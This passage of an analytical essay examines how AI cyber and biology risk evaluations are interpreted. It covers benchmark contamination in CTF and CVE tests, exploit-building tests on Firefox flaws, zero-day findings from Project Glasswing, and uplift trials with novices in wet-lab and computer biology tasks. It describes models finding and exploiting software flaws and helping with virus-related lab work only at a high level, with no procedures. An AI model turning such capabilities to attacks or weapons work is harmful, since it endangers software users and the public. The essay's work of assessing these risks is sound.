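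A perfect score also cannot rank the models that achieve it. Under the item response formula, if every puzzle has a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 1, a model with ability 6 has an 82% chance of a perfect record over 350 attempts, and a much stronger model with ability 8 has a 99% chance. Anthropic has met this problem well beyond cybersecurity, where it uses item response theory to combine hundreds of benchmarks into one index. Most of those benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes the estimate of that model's ability more uncertain.

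A cybersecurity test can still help identify weak models when its solutions may have been in their training data. A model that fails puzzles it had every opportunity to memorize is unlikely to be a capable attacker, provided that it had suitable tools and did not refuse.

### Old puzzles and live ones

Hundreds of CTF competitions take place each year, each with puzzles that have no write-ups yet. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) used five competitions from 2025 to compare AI agents' results on new and old puzzles. It tested three models, all now outdated, with two kinds of supporting software.

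Entering every agent as a separate team would have distorted the competition's rankings, so the agents shared one account. A program between them and the competition forwarded only the first correct flag for each puzzle. It also hid each agent's successes from the others, so every agent had to solve every puzzle for itself. The same agents then attempted 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a collection from competitions held between 2017 and 2023. They had up to three attempts at each puzzle, at about $3 per attempt.

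| Model | Old puzzles solved | Live puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All three models scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on the old puzzles as on the live ones. Recall is a plausible reason, since the models all have training cutoffs after 2023 and could have trained on the write-ups. The live puzzles may also have been harder. A public rating of competitions suggests that the two sets were broadly comparable in difficulty, but it rates whole events, not individual puzzles. A difference in difficulty would produce similar ratios across the models, but so could training on much the same write-ups. Lee and colleagues accept that they cannot separate the two effects.

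Lee and colleagues also told two of the models to rely on their own reasoning and not to use any pre-trained knowledge. The number of old puzzles solved fell from 49 out of 360 to 35, and they attribute much of the original success to contamination. The drop is weak evidence for this, because a model cannot switch off its memory on request and the instruction may also have discouraged it from using ordinary security knowledge. If the two sets of attempts were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Looking up answers had a clearer effect. Web search raised one agent's score on the old puzzles from 12.6% to 24.1%, partly because the agent copied flags.

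*PentestEval* (2025) tests models on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Many of the weaknesses are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. *PentestEval* compares each model's performance on flaws disclosed before its training cutoff with its performance on all other flaws. Models did not do consistently or substantially better on the earlier flaws, and the paper infers that exposure to public CVE information had little effect.

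That comparison also has a problem, because the second group combines flaws disclosed after the cutoff with flaws that were never disclosed or have no CVE entry. Some of these may be simple weaknesses of a very common type, and easy tasks in the second group could hide an advantage in the first. The two studies may also disagree because they concern different kinds of text. A CTF write-up explains a complete solution, whereas a catalogue entry may record little more than that a flaw exists and which versions of a program have it, so a model that remembered the entry would still have most of the work to do.

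Both studies compare groups of tasks, so neither can show whether a model recalled a particular solution. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) proposes examining execution traces, the records of what an agent did on each attempt. If an agent submits a correct flag without opening the files, it almost certainly recalled or copied the flag. A trace with wrong guesses, tests and revisions is much better evidence of reasoning. Traces are less informative when a model goes straight to the right technique, because a human expert who recognised the type of puzzle would do the same.

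Live competitions are the best protection against recalled solutions, but each can be used only once because its write-ups soon appear online. The next model needs a different competition, which may be easier or harder. The time limit also prevented Lee and colleagues from repeating their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Their live percentages correspond to 9 to 17 solved puzzles out of 176 for each combination of model and software, so a few lucky solves would change them noticeably.

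### Known flaws in real software

CTF organisers design their puzzles to be solvable, but real programs are larger and may have no flaw where the solver is looking. CyberGym narrows this difference with 1,507 tasks based on flaws already found in open-source projects. The model receives a general description of a flaw and must reproduce it in the actual code. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.65 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

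The training data may contain the original report of such a flaw, the repair, and the developers' discussion of both. The repair in particular shows which lines were wrong, so a model that remembers it can skip the search, although it still has to demonstrate the flaw in practice. The overall score of 0.83 combines tasks whose material may have been in the training data with any whose material was not. To estimate the effect of recall, an evaluator would have to divide the tasks by date and check that the groups were equally difficult.

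Anthropic built a newer test of this type from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in version 147 of the Firefox browser. The model receives 50 groups of crashes and tries to turn one of the underlying flaws into a working exploit, an attack that makes the program run the attacker's instructions. The test uses only part of the browser, without several of the usual defences. The model gets five attempts at each group, 250 in all, and earns half marks for partial control. Opus 4.6 had produced exploits only twice in several hundred attempts in earlier work with the same flaws, whereas Mythos Preview produced them very reliably.

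Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two flaws, so Anthropic removed those and ran the test again. If the model had relied on a stored solution for one or both, it should have failed. It still did better than the earlier models. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better after the removal. Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two most promising flaws, got stuck on them, and explored more widely once they were gone. A score on this test therefore depends partly on which flaws the evaluator includes.

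What an evaluation measures also depends on when the model was trained. Mozilla fixed the flaws used in the Firefox test with the release of Firefox 148, before Anthropic published its results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Claude Opus 5, which was tested on them in July, has a training cutoff in May 2026, so it could have trained on the fixes and on articles about them. Anthropic had also published descriptions of the test by then.

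Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed the public evidence on the Mythos models, warns against conflating them. Opus 5, for example, is better than its predecessor at finding flaws but remains far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity and attributes its skill to general improvement. This is consistent with the results for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was strong at hacking even without its developer's security training.

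Other tests combine many known weaknesses in an environment the model has never seen. Outside testers tried an early version of Mythos Preview on private cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a defined goal for the attacker. The model completed an attack on a simulated company network that the testers thought would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had done this. Because the range was private, the model could not have memorized a route through it. But the ranges are built to contain common faults, such as outdated software and reused passwords. The model had to notice these faults and link them into a long sequence, which is a demanding form of recombination.

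Many organisations are slow to patch known software flaws, so a high CyberGym score is a cause for concern whether the model recalled the flaws or worked them out.

### Flaws that nobody had reported

If a model finds a software flaw that nobody has reported, and a working demonstration confirms it, the model cannot have recalled a report of the flaw and must have learned something from examining the software. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can find such flaws, known as zero-days, in major operating systems and web browsers, and can turn many of them into exploits. People supply the supporting software and choose the target, but then give the model very little guidance.

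Mythos Preview may have trained on the code of an open-source program, but not on any description of its flaws. It has also found flaws in closed-source programs, whose code is not public, so its success does not depend on having trained on the program's code.

Familiarity with known flaws can still help a model find unreported ones in two ways. First, programmers copy code from one project to another, so an unreported flaw in one program may be a well-known flaw in a different one. Finding the copy is closer to recall than finding an original mistake. Second, and more often, the flaw is new but its type is old. A model can learn common programming mistakes from published flaws and then look for new instances. This takes reasoning about unfamiliar code, guided by a great deal of stored knowledge.

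The largest body of evidence comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026. It gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Published totals differ widely. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic post, refers to more than 10,000 flaws found by defenders. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws by October. Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 findings on November 2.

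The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reports to open-source projects. It leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products (KIberblick, *Glasswing*, 2026), so outsiders can check only the open-source part of the project.

The security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's security findings in November and was unimpressed. According to its report, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public and marked 217 as fixed. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE entries attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers were known to have exploited only two of those flaws.

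Much of this criticism concerns the project's usefulness, which is separate from how the model finds flaws. Repairs depend on volunteer developers having time to make them, and attackers' choices are weak evidence of whether a flaw was hard to find. The number of repairs has also risen. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November Anthropic had identified 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, with 629 findings confirmed as patched. KIberblick compared VulnCheck's claims with Anthropic's figures and considered some of the criticism justified and some a misreading.

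Duplicates and false alarms are more directly relevant to recall. Findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November. VulnCheck attributes this to other people finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting. If so, the model and those people found the flaws independently, and the model recalled nothing. But if another report was already public when the model searched, the model might have drawn on it, and the total number of duplicates does not show which report came first.

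False alarms matter because a program could find many real flaws just by flagging every line of code. Anthropic reports a true positive rate of 94.2%, the share of assessed findings that proved genuine. VulnCheck doubts this figure because many findings have been withdrawn or marked as duplicates. This objection is only partly sound, since a duplicate can still be a real flaw. VulnCheck has stronger evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's developers received reports from a newer Anthropic service that leaves more of the checking to them. Of the 25 published reports they had assessed, they confirmed six as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and rejected the other 19. This is only one project, but the result suggests that human checking contributed substantially to the 94.2% rate.

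Checking by people removed false reports, but it does not explain where the correct findings came from. Even if only VulnCheck's 442 entries count, there are far too many for recall to be a credible explanation. They provide much less information about the model's success rate. The totals also leave out how much code the models searched, what each finding cost, and how many flaws they missed.

### New flaws and new kinds of attack

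In September 2026 Anthropic wrote of Claude Opus 5.5, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." In the same summary, Anthropic said that the model equals or exceeds Claude Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. The quoted statement at first seems hard to reconcile with Glasswing, in which an older model found many unreported flaws.

The statements are compatible if "novel" refers to the kind of attack. A novel offensive capability would be one that skilled human attackers do not already have, such as a technique that works against a class of systems they had considered safe. Finding an unreported flaw of a familiar type would not count, because the method is already known. This reading is an inference, but a broader one that counted every unreported flaw as novel would conflict with what Anthropic has reported about its own models.

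If a model shows no sign of devising new attack techniques in these evaluations, that may be only modest evidence that it can't. A test such as Firefox 147 gives full marks to any exploit that works, whether the technique is original or decades old. To detect a new technique, experts would have to read the successful attacks and look for precedents, and they could make the same mistakes as reviewers who judge novelty in biology.

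Whether an attack uses a new technique or only a new flaw also matters less to the victim than the distinction between known and novel weapons matters in biology. When an attacker finds an unreported flaw, defenders have no patch to install, even if an ordinary mistake caused it. The skill is also no longer confined to restricted models. Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete exploits on its own, and that the company released it without meaningful safeguards. A cyber threshold that required novel techniques, as CB-2 requires novel weapons, would therefore leave out attacks that current models can already help carry out.

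## Trials of what people achieve with a model

An assessor can measure whether a model's answers help people without knowing how the model reaches them. In an uplift trial, researchers give some people a model and others only ordinary resources such as a search engine, set everyone the same work, and compare the results. If 30% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group did better just because its members were more talented.

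A trial that compares people working with and without a model can show whether the model helps, without determining whether it reasoned or recalled. If people succeed more often with the model, its help mattered even if all its advice was in a textbook, because the control group could have looked up the same textbook. The trial also tests whether good written answers lead to success in practical work, which evaluators have to assume when they rely on a question-and-answer test.

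Early trials were mostly too small to detect anything but a large effect. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares them (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4, now long outdated, with 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant. In 2025 an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight participants found no evidence of uplift. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports another pilot, with ten novices, in which the group with AI did somewhat better.

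### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no language models. Everyone first received four hours of training in using such models.

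Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to measure out small volumes of liquid accurately, grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy, and measure RNA. Together, these tasks imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers supplied goals but no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose materials. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

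The main measure, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was success at all three central tasks: the cells, the DNA and the virus. Four people with models managed this (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may therefore have greatly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. Doubling the odds from that rate would have raised success to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting that. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. The main result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

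The secondary results suggest some benefit. People with models succeeded at the cell task more often than people without them (68.8% versus 55.3%) and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), even with a lenient test for benefit only. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, people with models were also more likely to reach the step.

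After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This analysis deserves less weight than the main measure because they chose it afterwards, but the fairest reading of the trial is probably that AI gave modest and uncertain help.

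That was less than most experts had expected. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known. Their median forecasts were 12% success without models and 27% with them. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated novices the most, with forecasts of 30% and 40%.

### Wrong advice and unskilled hands

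One explanation for the low success rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells, which a chatbot can only describe. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND that supports the second explanation. It concerns a planning step in the DNA task that requires no manual skill, in which participants chose which of the supplied pieces to join and which standard method to use. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials requested the right ones. But many also requested wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used the right pieces and the right method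 in their final attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is generous because the people who planned well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, a good part of the apparent lack of manual skill came from planning mistakes made at a computer.

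The models' successes and failures are also consistent with the difference between recall and reasoning. Growing cells is routine and has many published instructions, and participants easily got usable steps from the models. The DNA task required a model to compare particular sequences and work out which would fit together, and the models often got this wrong. They may have recalled the general procedure but failed to apply it to a new case. Poor prompts probably contributed to the errors, because many novices did not know what information a model needed.

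### Novices at a computer

People gained much more from models of the same generation when they did all the work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered the written questions, alternating between having models and having only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and they typically did one longer task each, with or without models.

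In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times. The researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the change in accuracy. The table gives average scores, out of 1, on four of the tests.

| Test | Internet only | With models |
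|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 |

On the first two tests, novices with models also beat the experts, who averaged 0.222 and 0.310 without AI. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that a novice with a model could replace an expert.

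The task in the last row is the exception, as the models added nothing measurable there. The organisers had given every participant the scientific paper that described the underlying method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore only had to read the paper, not search the literature. If they are right, much of the models' value in the other tasks may have come from finding and recalling published knowledge. But the organisers had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help, which could also have affected the result.

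Ten people are a small sample for drawing conclusions about written questions, and some participants had experience evaluating language models, which an ordinary novice would lack. A few also found questions from two of the public benchmarks online. The team stopped collecting data early for one of these, Humanity's Last Exam. Novices with models outperformed the models alone most clearly on that benchmark, and leaked answers could explain some of that result.

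On most of the other tests, the best model alone outscored novices who had access to models. On one molecular biology test, it scored 0.492, while novices with access to several models averaged 0.253. The novices did not get, or did not trust, about half of what a model could have given them. A benchmark score can therefore overstate a novice's gain even on tasks that involve no laboratory work.

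### From test scores to practical help

The two trials used several of the same models, which already outscored experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Those models greatly improved novices' written answers but had no clear effect on whether novices could complete the laboratory work. High scores on biology questions therefore poorly predicted how much practical help the models would give.

One reason is that novices may describe a problem less clearly than a test question does. They are also less likely than experts to recognise a wrong answer.

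Practical work also involves a series of steps, and a model's help with one may do little for overall success if most people fail at a later one. Suppose a model raises the chance of making a sound plan from 20% to 60%, but only one person in ten can carry out the plan by hand. Overall success triples, from 2% to 6%. In a trial with 75 people in each group, we would expect one or two successes without the model and four or five with it, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

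The sizes of the two effects are also hard to compare directly. More than half of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, so even if everyone with a model had succeeded, their success rate would have been at most 1.8 times the internet group's. The ratio can be far larger on written tests where unaided novices score 5%.

Test scores can still be useful. The planning mistake that Rodriguez and colleagues found happened at a computer, so a test of that skill might have predicted it. A benchmark built around the steps where people get stuck should predict practical help better than one built around what experts find hard to answer.

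Small design choices can change what these results mean. Paskov, Lee and colleagues at RAND (2026) make this point about AI agents that carry out multi-step scientific tasks. In *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, they argue that how evaluators define, design, run, score and document an evaluation affects what it implies about risk, and that these choices often go unexplained. Their advice also applies to trials with people. In the laboratory trial, scoring one step differently reduced the number of plans counted as workable from 56 to 29.

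### Models change faster than trials

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, the models it had tested were no longer the best available. In a post for METR (2026), one of the organisers recalls that companies launched four leading models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

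The trial cannot show how much Claude Mythos 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would help a novice. Two findings suggest they would help more than models did in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they handle poor prompts better. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks. But even with better advice, a novice would still have to do the manual work. Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again after the results but before the reanalysis appeared. The median forecast was that only 7% of the group with models would succeed if the trial were repeated with 2026 models.

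METR's post proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper benchmarks that companies apply to every model. This could work if the developer can tighten the model's safeguards after a worrying result, but not for an open-weight model, because nobody can take back the copies that people have downloaded.

### Known procedures and novel threats

The participants resembled the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers known weapons. Even as a test of CB-1, the trial left out important obstacles. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. They also had only eight weeks, and a patient group with more time to learn might get more from the same model.

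The trial is much less informative about novel weapons. Every task had a well-documented solution, so a model could have helped by recalling it. Even a large uplift would not have shown that the models could help where no procedure exists. The lack of a clear uplift doesn't rule out such help either, because an expert might spot the wrong advice that misled novices and make good use of the rest. Assessors can ignore the difference between recall and reasoning only when their conclusions stay close to the tasks people attempted. To predict whether a model would help with an unsolved problem, they need to know how it produces its answers.

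According to METR's post, trials of expert teams working on novel designs are likely to be substantially harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work needs stricter oversight. CB-2 adds a further problem because it concerns whether a model can replace a rare specialist. A trial with 76 comparison teams, each with one such specialist, would need 76 of them, and Anthropic puts the worldwide total in the hundreds. Anthropic's tabletop exercises are more relevant to this question than the novice trials, but they have no control group, so they cannot measure uplift in the same way.
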